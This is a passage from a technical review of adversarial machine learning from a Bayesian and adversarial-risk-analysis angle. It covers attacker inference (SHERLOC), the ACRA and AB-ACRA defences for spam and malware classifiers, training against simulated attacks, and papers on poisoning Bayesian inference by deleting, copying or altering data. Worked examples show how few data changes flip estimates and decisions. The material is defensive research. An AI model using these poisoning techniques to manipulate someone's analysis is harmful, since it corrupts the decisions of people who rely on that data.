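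SHERLOC searches for an attacker whose best attacks lie as close as possible to the observed ones:

minimise Σᵢ ‖δᵢ − δ*(xᵢ; knowledge, capability, objective)‖,

where δᵢ is the observed change to input xᵢ and δ* is the change that the hypothetical attacker would make. To compute δᵢ, the defender needs the clean original of every attacked input. She also has to know the mathematical form of the attacker's problem. The method therefore can't work from altered inputs alone, whereas ACRA doesn't need the original of the message it classifies.

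On synthetic data, the inferred attackers reproduced the real attacks almost perfectly. The table shows how well the best version of SHERLOC in each setting recovered the attacker's actual characteristics. A score of 1 is as good as knowing the truth, and 0 is no better than the starting guess.

| | Linear, 2 features | Linear, 16 features | Quadratic, 2 features | Quadratic, 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
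| Capability | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Objective | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Knowledge | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.02–0.34 | 0.64–0.72 |

The perfect capability score for the linear model with two features depended on the defender knowing how unequal the attacker's costs were. The defender still had to learn which directions had the lower costs. With two features, this means finding a single angle, which one attack can determine, but with 16 features there are 120 unknown angles.

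Quadratic models reveal more about the attacker because the attacker's best change varies with the input, so each attack adds a different constraint. The attacker's knowledge was still hard to recover. In a test with 12 features, increasing the observed attacks from 100 to 5,000 raised the knowledge score only from about 0.47 to 0.50.

Learning the attacker's behaviour was harder with real data. With a quadratic model of handwritten digits, the score was 0.87 to 0.95 for the attacker's objective but only 0.19 to 0.49 for capability. On a breast-cancer data set with 30 features, the capability estimate scored −4.4, much worse than the starting guess.

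Choi and colleagues then used the inferred attacker to defend the model, adding a training penalty based on the attacks he would make. They measured the resulting improvement as a share of the improvement the defender would get from knowing the true attacker. When she had to infer his knowledge, this share was 0.89 to 1.00, even for a linear digit model on which the knowledge score was close to zero. When she had to infer his objective, it was 0.72 to 1.05, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 for a control that had the same background information but no observed attacks.

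Although these shares are large, the total possible improvement was small. In the classification tests, even perfect information about the attacker raised the probability assigned to the true class by only 0.02 to 0.065. For capability, the possible improvement was generally below 0.02, too small for a meaningful comparison.

The defence can work even if the defender has the wrong model of the attacker, as long as the model predicts his attacks correctly. The ambiguity matters more when she wants to predict his response to a new defence. If she gives feature 2 twice the weight of feature 1 in the filter, and both spammers from the earlier example find out, the one with equal costs will change feature 2 twice as much as feature 1, while the one with a lower cost for feature 1 will change both equally. Her old data fit both spammers, so her forecast depends on how plausible she finds each set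 of costs.

SHERLOC can incorporate such judgements. One version favours attackers whose model of the filter could have come from training on similar data. An ARA defender could likewise start with her distributions over the attacker's costs and aims and update them as she observes attacks. But if two possible attackers would have made exactly the same attacks, no number of observations would change the ratio of the probabilities she initially gave them.

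## Extending the defence to any classifier: malware and images, 2020 to 2024

ACRA works only with generative classifiers and two classes, which excludes most of the models defenders use. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* (2020) removes both restrictions. One of its two methods corrects predictions as inputs arrive and works with any classifier that outputs probabilities. The other protects models during training and requires a differentiable model, such as a neural network. Gallego and colleagues published the final version in *Statistical Science* in August 2024. The malware accuracies and energy gaps given here come from the April 2020 version.

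The same group, Rios Insua and colleagues, described the general scheme in a companion paper, which appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2023 with the new subtitle "Bayesian Perspectives".

### One forecast, two places to use it

Naveiro's lecture slides, *Adversarial ML*, list the scheme's three steps as gathering intelligence, forecasting likely attacks and protecting the algorithm. In the first step, the defender models what the attacker would do on seeing an input x. In the second, she adds her uncertainty about the attacker, which turns the model into a probability distribution p(x'|x) over altered inputs. ARA is one way to produce this forecast, but the third step can use a forecast from any source.

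The third step comes in two forms. In the first, the defender trains her classifier on clean data as usual and corrects its predictions in operation. When x' arrives, she averages over the inputs that may lie behind it:

p(y|x') = ∫ p(y|x) p(x|x') dx.

In the second, she changes what the model learns. An ordinary Bayesian classifier uses the posterior p(θ|D), where D is the clean training data. The protected classifier uses

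∫ p(θ|D̃) p(D̃|D) dD̃,

where D̃ is a version of the training data as it would look after an attack. The defender simulates many such data sets, finds the posterior for each, and mixes them.

Suppose, for example, one of ten spam emails in the clean data contains the word "meeting". With a uniform prior, the posterior mean for the word's rate in spam is 2/12, or 0.17. Suppose the defender also expects spammers to add the word to each of the other nine emails with probability 0.8. Her simulated data sets then have an average of 8.2 spam emails with the word, so the mixture has a mean of 9.2/12, or 0.77. Its standard deviation is about 0.15, compared with about 0.12 if she knew how many emails the spammers would alter.

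The defender creates the simulated attacks in D̃ by altering copies of her training data, to prepare for later evasion attacks. She still assumes that the original data are clean, so the simulated attacks do not represent poisoning.

A defender who corrects predictions in operation can quickly revise her forecast of the attacker without retraining, but she has to do extra work for every input. A defender who trains on simulated attacks does the extra work once, during training, and then classifies new inputs at normal speed. In 2025, Arce and colleagues called the first approach reactive and the second proactive. Rios Insua and colleagues had used the same words more broadly in 2020, counting frequent retraining and checks by human experts among the reactive defences.

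The scheme is also meant for problems other than classification. Naveiro gives the example of a retailer who decides how much stock to hold from past sales. Tampering with the sales record lowers the recommended stock from 136 units to 116. (The slide describes this as a 20% reduction, but it is about 15%.)

### Finding the originals by simulation

To correct predictions in operation, the defender needs draws from p(x|x'), the distribution of possible originals given what she received. She has no formula for it. What she can do is run the process forwards, from a clean input to an altered one. The 2020 paper therefore uses approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), a standard way of working backwards from a simulator, and calls the resulting defence AB-ACRA. The sampler works like this:

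1. Draw a clean input x.
2. Draw one set of utilities and beliefs for the attacker, and find the altered input x̃' that is best for him.
3. Keep x if x̃' resembles the observed input x', and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat until there are enough kept inputs.

The kept inputs are the draws from p(x|x'). The defender runs her ordinary classifier on each, averages the label probabilities, and picks the label with the highest expected utility.

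Step 2 takes much less computation than in ACRA. ACRA had to estimate the probability of each attack, which took 1,000 simulated decisions for every possible original. The ABC sampler needs only one simulated decision per draw, because likely attacks turn up more often among the draws.

The two-word spam filter from the discussion of ACRA can serve as a test. There, 40% of mail was spam, and spammers added "meeting" to 80% of the spam that contained only "free". Suppose an email with both words arrives, and the defender simulates 1,000 clean emails. The table shows the expected counts.

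| Original email | Draws | Kept | Spam among the kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| "free" only | 300 | 192 | 192 |
| both | 130 | 130 | 40 |
| "meeting" only | 190 | 0 | 0 |
| neither | 380 | 0 | 0 |

About 60% of the kept emails originally contained only "free". The ordinary classifier gives such an email a spam probability of 0.80, and an email with both words 0.31. The weighted average is 0.60, so a defender who considers both errors equally bad blocks the message. Without the correction she would have used 0.31 and delivered it.

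### What the average leaves out

In the last column of the table, 232 of the 322 kept emails are spam, so the answer is different, at 72%. This is the right probability under the defender's forecast, and the one ACRA would use.

The difference arises because the formula uses p(y|x), the label probability for an untouched input. It assumes that a defender who knows the original learns nothing more about the label from the alteration. In this example, however, only spammers add words, so an email that went from "free" to both words is certainly spam. The average still gives it a spam probability of 0.80.

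The error is more serious for mail that nobody altered. An email with just "free" has one possible original, itself, so the average stays at 0.80 and the filter blocks it. ACRA delivers it because only 48 of the 108 emails per thousand that still contain just "free", or 44%, are spam. The averaging formula can't produce this result under any forecast.

The defender can easily repair the formula by drawing a label along with each clean input, letting the simulated attacker act only if he would disguise that label, and counting the labels of the draws she keeps. In the example, this gives 72% and 44%. The formula needs no repair when the attacker's choice depends only on the input and not on its true class, as when a vandal defaces road signs regardless of what they say.

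### Tolerance and summaries

Simulated emails often match the observed one exactly when there are only two words, but almost never when there are many features. For example, if an input has 76 yes-or-no features, and a simulated input agrees with the observed one on each feature independently with probability 0.8, an exact match occurs about once in 23 million draws.

ABC therefore accepts near matches. The defender keeps x if

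distance( s(x̃'), s(x') ) ≤ δ,

where δ is the tolerance and s is a summary of the input. In the example, accepting one mismatched feature raises the rate to about one draw in 1.2 million, and accepting two raises it to one in 117,000.

A higher tolerance reduces accuracy. If δ = 0 and the summary loses no information, the kept draws follow p(x|x') exactly. As δ grows, the defender keeps more inputs unrelated to the observed one. If she kept everything, she would average over all clean inputs, and every email would get the same spam probability of 40%.

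The summary s reduces the number of features that have to match. With 11 features instead of 76, the chance of an exact match in the example rises to 8.6%. A sensible summary keeps the features that matter most for the label and for the attacker's decision, but a poor one can drop information the defender needs. If the spam filter's summary left out "meeting", every email containing "free" would have the same summary. Counting the labels of the kept draws would then give all of these emails a spam probability of 65%, instead of 72% for those that also contain "meeting" and 44% for those that don't.

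Steps 1 and 2 don't involve the observed input, so a defender can save a lot of computing by simulating a large table of originals and their altered versions once, then looking up near matches whenever a new input arrives. She needs to rebuild the table only when she changes her forecast of the attacker or when the attacker has reason to revise his beliefs about her classifier. She can also skip ABC when the attacker can make very few changes. For example, if he can flip at most one of 76 features, there are only 77 possible originals, and she can evaluate each one.

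AB-ACRA still needs a source of clean inputs, but unlike ACRA, it doesn't need a separate model of each class. A defender can fit a single model to all her clean data or sample from the data directly. Sampling directly works badly if the true original is unlike anything she has collected, because the sampler can return only inputs that are in her data.

### Attackers who prefer some errors to others

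With more than two classes, the attacker may care which wrong label the classifier assigns. In an invented example, the defender's classifier can label a piece of malware from family A as A, B, C or harmless. The attacker is choosing between two changes to the malware and expects the label probabilities shown here.

| | A | B | C | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
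| Second change | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A malware author who wants the malware to run undisturbed needs the label "harmless", so prefers the first change. An author who wants to send the defender's analysts to the wrong remedy accepts any label except A, so prefers the second change, which succeeds with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. If the defender doesn't know which kind of author she faces, she can give each a probability and draw one at the start of every simulated decision.

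The attacker's beliefs also become more complicated. In ACRA, the defender needed a beta distribution for a single number, the chance of detection. Now she needs a distribution over a set of label probabilities that add up to 1, and the standard choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta to more than two outcomes.

### The malware test

*Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* tests AB-ACRA on malware data with 76 binary features and four classes. The simulated attacker could alter one feature. The experiment had ten repetitions, with these average accuracies:

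| Data | Defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 0.68 |
| Attacked | none | 0.52 |
| Attacked | average over originals drawn uniformly | 0.52 |
| Attacked | AB-ACRA | 0.66 |

Changing one feature in 76 cost the classifier 16 percentage points, and AB-ACRA recovered 14 of them.

The third row is a control that uses the same classifier and also averages over possible originals, but treats all of them as equally likely. Averaging alone brought no gain on these data, even though it smooths out the classifier's reaction to any one feature.

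This may be because a uniform average over the possible originals gives the true one almost no influence. Suppose the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.9 for the original program and 0.2 for the altered one. If at most one feature has changed, there are 77 possible originals, including the observed program itself. Most differ from the observed program in a feature that has little effect on the label, so the classifier gives the true class about 0.2 for those too. The uniform average is then (0.9 + 76 × 0.2)/77, or 0.21. If the sampler gave the true original half the weight, the average would be 0.55.

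In the two-word example, uniform weights also lead to the wrong decision. The email with both words has three possible originals, for which the classifier gives spam probabilities of 0.80, 0.31 and 0.21. Their plain average is 0.44, so the filter delivers the message.

The model of the attacker may not account for the whole gain over uniform sampling. AB-ACRA weights originals by p(x|x'), which is proportional to p(x'|x) p(x). The first factor is the forecast of the attack, and the second is how common each original is among clean inputs. Uniform sampling drops both, so comparing it with AB-ACRA doesn't separate their effects. Testing a third rule that draws originals in proportion to p(x) alone would separate them. If that rule did nearly as well as AB-ACRA, a defender could skip specifying the attacker's utilities and beliefs.

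The classifier was mediocre even without an attack. Its accuracy on clean data was 0.68, so it mislabelled nearly a third of the programs. AB-ACRA brought accuracy under attack almost back to 0.68. It is designed to undo the damage from an attack and can't correct errors that the classifier would have made anyway.

### Moving the work into training

A photograph can be altered in far too many ways for this kind of search, and a system that labels images in real time can't simulate thousands of attacks on each one. The second method therefore simulates the attacks during training.

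It applies to differentiable classifiers, such as logistic regression and neural networks, for which the defender can calculate how the output responds to a small change in the input. A random forest has no useful gradient because its output changes in jumps, so the defender has to use AB-ACRA instead.

To simulate an attack on a training image, the defender takes a series of gradient steps that raise the model's loss, and adds random noise at each step. In its standard form, known as Langevin dynamics, the update is

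xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) + √(2η) ξₜ,

where η is the step size and ξₜ is a fresh draw of normal noise with variance 1. If the steps are small and there are enough of them, the process visits each image with a probability proportional to exp(L). An image whose loss is higher by 1 then comes up about 2.7 times as often. The noise makes the simulated attacker likely to find damaging changes without making him certain to find the worst one. In training, the runs are short, so that the altered image stays close to the original.

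The step size η and the number of steps are random too. If η lies between 0.01 and 0.03, the number of steps lies between 5 and 15, and the gradient for some pixel stays at 1, the attack moves that pixel by between 0.05 and 0.45, ignoring the noise. The network therefore trains against both weak and strong simulated attackers. Ordinary adversarial training uses a fixed limit, as if the defender knew exactly how far the attacker would go.

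If the defender fixes the step size and the number of steps, removes the noise, and adds PGD's sign function and projection, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training. But she needs to keep the gradient, because Goodfellow and colleagues found that random noise alone gave almost no protection.

Unlike ACRA's spammer, this attacker has no costs, attitude to risk or beliefs about detection. He wants only to raise the defender's loss. The randomness represents the defender's uncertainty about his strength and skill. She can give him other aims by replacing L with a utility function she designs, provided it has a gradient. But gradient steps can't represent every alteration. Rios Insua and colleagues mention calls to model more realistic attacks than small changes to every pixel, such as a conspicuous printed patch that the attacker places in the scene.

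### Many networks instead of one

The defender is also uncertain about the model's parameters θ, so she samples those as well. She updates them in the same noisy way, but with steps that lower the loss, and saves the parameters at intervals. Each saved set is approximately a draw from the posterior. To classify an image, she averages the predictions over the saved sets.

Averaging may help because the simulated attacks vary with the parameters, so the training images contain a wider range of alterations. It may also help because an attack that fools one set of parameters may not fool another, so the attacker has to find a change that works on the average. This second advantage is smaller against an attacker who knows about the averaging, since he can also average the gradients over the parameter sets.

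Sampling the parameters of a large network is hard because a single chain of noisy updates can spend a long time among very similar parameter values. Gallego Alcalá works on this problem in his thesis before turning to attacks. One of his samplers runs several chains at once and adds a force that pushes them apart, so together they cover more of the posterior.

The training also includes a penalty that encourages the model to consider the clean image and its attacked copy equally probable as images. One simple way to combine the parts, for a training image x with label y and a simulated attack x', is to minimise

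−log p(y|x, θ) − log p(y|x', θ) + λ |log p_θ(x) − log p_θ(x')| − (1/n) log p(θ).

The first two terms reward correct labels on clean and attacked images, respectively. The third is the penalty, with a weight λ that the defender chooses. The last is the prior on the parameters, divided by the number of training images, n, so that it counts only once in the total.

### Digits under attack

The group tested the training method on the MNIST digits. Naveiro reports that a simple convolutional network with no defence labelled 99% of clean digits correctly, and 62% after an FGSM attack. In his example, the network labels an attacked 2 as a 7, although a person still sees a 2. Networks trained on the simulated attacks kept more of their accuracy than undefended ones against both FGSM and PGD.

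Both are white-box attacks, which makes the test hard, but the attackers behave much as the training method assumes, following only the gradient of the loss. The test doesn't measure how well the networks would do against somebody who crops an image or sticks a label on it. Digits are also an easy subject, and ordinary adversarial training had already protected them far better than it protected colour photographs.

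The penalty also had its intended effect of reducing the energy gap between clean and attacked images. The 2020 paper reports a gap of 0.070 for the network trained with the penalty, and gaps of 2.204 and 1.763 for the two networks trained without it. An image's energy is, up to a constant, minus the logarithm of the density that the model gives it, so these gaps correspond to density ratios of about 1.07, 9.1 and 5.8.

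Independent evidence links the gap to robustness. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2025) tracked the energy difference between clean and attacked images while networks trained on two sets of small colour photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One of the training methods used a randomised version of FGSM, a one-step attack. Networks trained on one-step attacks sometimes suddenly lose their resistance to attacks with more steps, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. When this happened, the energy difference rose sharply, along with the error under PGD.

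A large gap may therefore be a warning sign. A small gap is much weaker evidence, and the reason lies in how a classifier comes to have a density at all. A neural network computes a score f_k(x) for each class k. The usual construction turns these scores into both a label probability and a density:

p(y|x) = exp f_y(x) / Σₖ exp f_k(x), and p(x) ∝ Σₖ exp f_k(x).

Adding the same number to every score changes the density but not the label probabilities. For example, scores of 3 and 1 give the first class a probability of 0.88, as do scores of 5 and 3, but the density is 7.4 times as high with the second pair. A network could therefore make the density the same for every image by subtracting a suitable amount from each image's scores. Its energy gap would fall to zero, but every attack that had fooled it before would still work.

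The trained networks may instead have closed the gap by learning features that an attack barely affects, which would make them more robust. One could test this by comparing the accuracy under attack of networks that differ only in whether their training included the penalty.

### A step that uses the wrong density

The penalty also has a theoretical purpose, which is to make p(x) ≈ p(x'). The defender wants p(x|x'), the distribution of the original input given the altered one, but the simulated attacks give her p(x'|x), the distribution of the altered input given the original. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* argues that the two are approximately equal if p(x) ≈ p(x'), so she can use the second in place of the first.

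Bayes' rule does contain a ratio that would cancel:

p(x|x') = p(x'|x) p(x) / p_A(x'), where p_A(x') = ∫ p(x'|z) p(z) dz.

But the denominator is p_A(x'), the density of x' among the inputs that reach the defender after the attacks, whereas the penalty concerns the density of x' among clean inputs. Writing both as p(x') makes them look like the same quantity.

The argument can fail even when the condition holds exactly. Suppose there are four inputs, A, B, C and D, and each makes up a quarter of the clean data. The attacker always turns A and B into C, and leaves C and D alone. A and C are equally common among clean inputs, so p(x) = p(x'). The probability that A becomes C is 1. But when the defender receives C, the probability that it was originally A is only one third, because inputs that were originally B or C also arrive as C. After the attack, C accounts for three quarters of the inputs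 she receives, so the correct ratio in Bayes' rule is 0.25/0.75.

When all clean inputs are equally common, the two conditional probabilities agree only if the probabilities of arriving at x' from each possible original, including x' itself, add up to 1. In the example they add up to 3. This total tends to be high for inputs that make good disguises, because many attackers will choose them, so the approximation is likely to be worst for those inputs.

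Part of the argument is still correct. For a given x', the denominator is the same for every possible original. If the originals are equally common, their probabilities given x' are therefore proportional to p(x'|x), and the defender only has to rescale these values to add up to 1. In the example, this correctly gives A, B and C one third each. But she has to calculate p(x'|x) for each candidate. She can't rely on running the attack simulator from x' to recover the original, because attacks often run in only one direction. A spammer who adds words to an email with "free" may produce one with both words, and adding more words won't turn it back into the original.

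The penalty also can't make the originals equally common. Training changes the network's parameters, and therefore the density it assigns to each input, but not how often the inputs occur. In the two-word example, 30% of clean mail contains only "free" and 13% contains both words. If the penalty led a model to assign these two kinds of mail equal densities, those densities would be wrong, and so would the results of using them in Bayes' rule.

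The training method doesn't need to reconstruct the original input. The defender takes a clean input with its correct label, simulates an attack on it, and trains the network on the altered input with the same label. Over many repetitions, the altered inputs and labels occur together as often as her forecast implies. A flexible enough network with enough of these examples learns p(y|x') directly.

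In the two-word example, she would alter 192 of every 1,000 training emails. Of the 322 emails that then contained both words, 232 would be spam, so the network would learn the correct probability of 72%. It would also learn the correct 44% for emails with only "free", which AB-ACRA's averaging formula does not give. This requires the simulated attacker to alter only the inputs that a real one would, and the share of attacked inputs in training to match the forecast. A defender who trains on an equal mix of clean and attacked copies of every input implicitly forecasts that half of all inputs will arrive altered.

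## Attacks on Bayesian inference through training data and inputs, 2021 to 2026

All the defences described so far assume unaltered training data. Since 2021, several of the same researchers have studied Bayesian inference without this assumption. The work on hypothesis tests and hidden Markov models uses ARA, but the later papers on poisoning do not. Those papers take the attacker's side and assume that he knows the defender's data and model.

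### Tampered evidence

González-Ortega, Ríos Insua and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothesis Testing in Presence of Adversaries*, advise a defender who has to choose between two hypotheses, θ₀ and θ₁, using data that an adversary may have changed. He can alter the data she receives or change a parameter of the process that generates them. She sees only the altered observation y, so she averages over his possible attacks a and the possible originals x:

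p(y|θᵢ) = Σₐ p(a) ∫ p(y|x, a) p(x|θᵢ) dx.

The defender forecasts p(a) by simulating the attacker's decision many times, as in ACRA. She then uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each hypothesis and chooses the one with the lower expected loss.

In an invented example, a buyer must decide whether a supplier's parts last two years on average or only one. She considers both equally likely, and lifetimes follow an exponential distribution. Her loss is 1 if she accepts bad parts and 0.75 if she rejects good ones. The supplier reports how long one test part lasted. If she trusts him, she should accept the parts when the reported lifetime exceeds 1.96 years.

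A supplier with bad parts can double the figure, and a doubled lifetime from a bad part has exactly the same distribution as an honest lifetime from a good one. If q is her probability that a supplier with bad parts does this, she should accept only when the reported life exceeds

2 ln( 2(1 − q) / (0.75 − q) ) years.

She needs a separate forecast for each hypothesis because the supplier knows which one is true. At q = 0.5, the threshold rises to 2.77 years. Once q reaches 0.75, she should reject the parts whatever lifetime he reports. Her forecast of the attacker therefore determines both the threshold and how useful the data are.

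### Advice for an uncertain attacker

Caballero, Camacho and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Hidden-Markov-Model Inferences by Corrupting Batch Data*, use ARA to advise the attacker. A hidden Markov model infers a sequence of unobserved states from a sequence of noisy signals. Engineers have used such models to recognize speech and detect network intrusions. The attacker alters a batch of signals to mislead whoever runs the model. Because he is unsure about some of the quantities that determine the result, he puts probability distributions on them and looks for the alteration with the highest expected utility.

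Caballero and colleagues consider three kinds of inference. Filtering estimates the current state, smoothing estimates a past state from the whole batch, and decoding finds the most probable sequence of states. The best attack can differ among the three. Suppose a security team assumes that an intruder is present in the first hour with probability 0.1, and that the intruder's presence or absence carries over to the next hour with probability 0.9. Alerts occur in 70% of hours with an intruder and 10% of hours without one. The first hour is quiet and the next two have alerts.

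| Signals the team receives | Probability of an intruder in hour 3 (filtering) | Probability of an intruder in hour 2 (smoothing) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Alert in hour 2 suppressed | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Alert in hour 3 suppressed | 0.25 | 0.31 |

An intruder who can suppress one alert should suppress the last one if the team wants to know whether he is there now, and the earlier one if the team wants to reconstruct what happened in hour 2. The best choice also depends on the probabilities in the team's model, which he may know only roughly.

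Caballero and colleagues developed three approximate ways to search for good alterations, and on larger models they had to trade attack quality against computing time. In their case study, they attacked a model that labels words with their parts of speech. Koch's master's thesis from the same year, *Metaheuristics for White-box Path Attraction Attacks in Hidden Markov Models* (2024), instead gave the attacker full knowledge. In preliminary tests, some combinations of model and attack severely degraded performance.

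### Deleting and copying observations

The poisoning papers also leave out the attacker's uncertainty. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) assumes that the attacker knows the data, the prior and the likelihood, and that the defender doesn't suspect there is an attacker. Neither side forecasts what the other will do, so the method isn't adversarial risk analysis.

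The attacker can't invent or edit observations. He can only delete them or add copies. Each observation Xᵢ gets a whole-number weight wᵢ, which is 0 if he deletes it, 1 if he leaves it alone and 2 or more if he copies it. The defender then unknowingly computes the weighted posterior

π_w(θ|X) ∝ π(θ) Πᵢ p(Xᵢ|θ)^wᵢ.

In the earlier example, 3 of 8 spam emails contained a certain word, and the posterior mean for its frequency was 0.4. Deleting two of the three emails with the word lowers the mean to 0.25. Copying two of the emails without the word lowers it only to 0.33.

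The attacker describes what he wants the defender to believe as a complete distribution, the target posterior π_A, and solves

minimise KL(π_A ‖ π_w), subject to Σ |wᵢ − 1| ≤ B and wᵢ ≤ L.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the poisoned posterior is from the target and is zero only when they are the same. To keep the attack inconspicuous, the budget B limits the number of deletions and extra copies, and L limits how often any observation can appear. A complete target lets the attacker specify a change to one belief and no change to the others, so that nothing else in the defender's results looks odd.

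In a simulated regression with 100 observations and a true slope of 0.3, the attacker aimed to move the posterior's mean slope to zero without otherwise changing the posterior. After 20 changes to the data, the poisoned posterior overlapped substantially with this target, and after 30 the two means almost coincided. The attack worked much better on noisier data. Ten changes had almost no effect when the points lay close to the line, but they reduced the average slope to about 0.05 when the noise had a standard deviation of 1.

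The attacker can also change how confident the defender is in an estimate. In the same regression, 25 changes doubled the posterior standard deviation of the slope and 40 nearly tripled it. Extreme values of the predictor make the slope estimate more precise, so deleting those observations quickly makes the defender less sure. Reducing the standard deviation was harder. With 35 or more changes it fell by only about a quarter, and the mean also shifted.

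### Real data and the choice of prior

Carreau and colleagues then attacked a regression of Boston house prices on 13 predictors, using data from 404 homes. With 30 changes, about 7% of the data, they lowered the mean coefficient for the number of rooms from 3.2 to 0.8 and left the coefficient for the age of the house almost unchanged.

The attacker doesn't need to know the defender's prior exactly. Whatever prior the defender used, the attacker in the table's last column assumed a horseshoe prior, which pulls most coefficients towards zero.

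| Defender's prior for the rooms coefficient | Mean, clean data | Mean, attacker knows the prior | Mean, attacker assumes a horseshoe prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horseshoe | 3.21 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Vague | 3.15 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Centred on 3, variance 0.1 | 3.14 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Centred on 3, variance 0.01 | 3.10 | 1.38 | 1.59 |

The narrowest prior gave the most protection, although the attacker still cut the estimate by about half. This prior helped only because it was centred near the value that the clean data supported. An equally narrow prior centred on zero would have helped the attacker by pulling the estimate toward zero.

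In a randomised trial of microcredit with 16,560 Mexican businesses, the estimated effect of a loan on profit had a mean of −4.71 on the clean data, with a 95% interval that included zero. After 20 changes, or 0.12% of the data, the mean was 6.28 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker who expands the programme whenever the interval lies above zero would have expanded it only on the altered data.

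Much of this vulnerability comes from a few extreme profits rather than from a general weakness of Bayesian inference on large data sets. The posterior standard deviation fell from 6.02 to 3.22, which is possible with so few changes only if the estimated variance of profits fell by about 70%. If profits had been normally distributed and the two groups equal in size, 20 deletions could have moved the estimate by only about half its standard deviation, but the real attack moved it by 1.8 standard deviations. The defender's regression assumed normally distributed errors, and a model that allowed for extreme profits would probably have been much harder to manipulate.

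### Changing values instead of counts

*Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) describes a companion paper by Caballero, Naveiro and Brian Lunday, published the same year in *Bayesian Analysis*. In the companion paper, the attacker changes the recorded values themselves, again aiming for a complete target posterior. The analysis covers exponential-family models with conjugate priors, which include many standard models for averages, counts and proportions. In these models, the posterior has the same form as the prior and depends on the data only through a few totals.

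An attacker can shift an estimate with small changes to the data. If a defender estimates an average from 100 readings with a known spread, the attacker can raise the sample average by 0.1 by adding 0.1 to every reading. Checks for missing records, duplicates or outliers would not reveal the change.

### Aiming at one average, or at the decision

A complete target posterior is more than most attackers need. Someone who wants a single coefficient to look like zero may not care about the other twelve. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas therefore let the attacker list only the posterior averages he cares about, E[h₁(θ)], E[h₂(θ)] and so on, with a desired value mⱼ for each, and minimise

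Σⱼ ( E_w[hⱼ(θ)] − mⱼ )²,

where E_w is the average under the weighted posterior. The budget works as before. (This is a special case of the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that can also compare them in full.)

The paper compares the two kinds of target on a simulated regression with 200 observations and two predictors with a correlation of 0.8. The attacker wants the mean of the first coefficient to be 0 and can make up to 100 changes, a limit the paper calls deliberately large.

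| Posterior mean | Clean data | Only the first mean targeted, 100 changes | Whole posterior targeted, 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coefficient | about 2 | about 0 | about 0.5 |
| Second coefficient | about −0.8 | about 0.7 | about −0.6 |

The attacker who targeted only the first coefficient's mean reached the target, but the second coefficient changed a lot. When two predictors are positively correlated, the data determine the sum of their coefficients more precisely than the difference. At a correlation of 0.8, the data contain nine times as much information about the sum as about the difference. This attacker could let the second coefficient rise as the first fell, so the sum changed only from about 1.2 to 0.7. The attacker who also wanted to keep the second coefficient in place had to move the sum to −0.8, against much stronger evidence, and got only part of the way. At a correlation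 of 0.2, the two attacks shifted the first coefficient equally.

In the test on real data, the attacker could only delete observations. A survey of 152 soil samples along the river Meuse linked frequent flooding with higher zinc concentrations, which might lead a regulator to restrict building on flood-prone land. The flooding coefficient had a mean of 0.42 and a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.66. Deleting 20 samples moved the mean to 0.05 and the interval to −0.21 to 0.30. The interval became hardly any wider, so its width would not alert the regulator to the attack.

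An attacker often wants the defender to make a particular decision, whatever the defender believes. A Bayesian defender takes the action with the highest expected utility, so only the differences between expected utilities matter. With the earlier payoffs for a spam filter, the expected utility of "spam" minus that of "legitimate" is 8p − 6, where p is the probability of spam. If an attack lowers p from 0.99 to 0.76, this gap shrinks from 1.92 to 0.08, but the filter still blocks the message. If p falls further to 0.74, the gap becomes −0.08 and the filter delivers the message.

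In general, if the attacker wants the defender to take action d_A, the gap for each rival action d_k is

g_k(θ) = u(d_k, θ) − u(d_A, θ).

She chooses d_A if every gap has a negative posterior average. With K actions, the attacker therefore needs to control only K − 1 averages, regardless of how many parameters the model has.

The example is a radon survey of 919 homes in 85 Minnesota counties. A regulator has to decide whether to order work costing 2,000 on a new home in Lake County. On the clean data, the expected health cost of doing nothing was about 2,188, so the regulator would order the work. A developer who wants to avoid the work can delete homes from the survey, but not those in Lake County. Deleting seven homes in five other counties lowered the expected health cost to 1,976 and reversed the decision.

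Homes in other counties affect the result for Lake County because the model shares information between counties, which improves estimates for counties with few measurements. The model also assumes the same variability among homes in every county. Health costs rise in proportion to the radon level, and the model treats the logarithm of that level as normal with mean m and variance s². The average level is then exp(m + s²/2), so deletions that make homes look less variable lower the expected cost even if m stays the same. The shared information and the lower variability both contributed to the change for Lake County.

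The attack involves only seven of the 919 homes, but Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas picked Lake County because the decision there was close. By the regulator's own utilities and the clean data, the wrong decision costs her only 188 on average, less than a tenth of the price of the work. The easiest decisions to flip tend to be those where she was nearly indifferent. The harm would be greater if one poisoned survey led to the same mistake for many homes, or if her utilities left out people the decision affects.

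### Altered inputs and stated uncertainty

Bayesian models report how uncertain their predictions are, and some researchers have suggested that this helps them resist attacks. Arce and colleagues cite work from 2024 showing that such resistance isn't guaranteed. Their own evasion attacks change an input x to an input x' within a fixed distance ε of x. One attack moves an average under the predictive distribution, such as the predicted value or an expected utility, towards a number the attacker chooses. The other moves the entire predictive distribution towards a target, which lets the attacker choose how confident the prediction looks. The main versions assume a fully informed attacker, and extensions cover attackers with partial knowledge.

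Their simplest test case is a linear regression with two predictors, coefficients of −1 and 2, a noise variance of 1 and 700 training observations. For an input x, the prediction is normal, with

mean xᵀμₙ and variance xᵀΛₙ⁻¹x + σ²,

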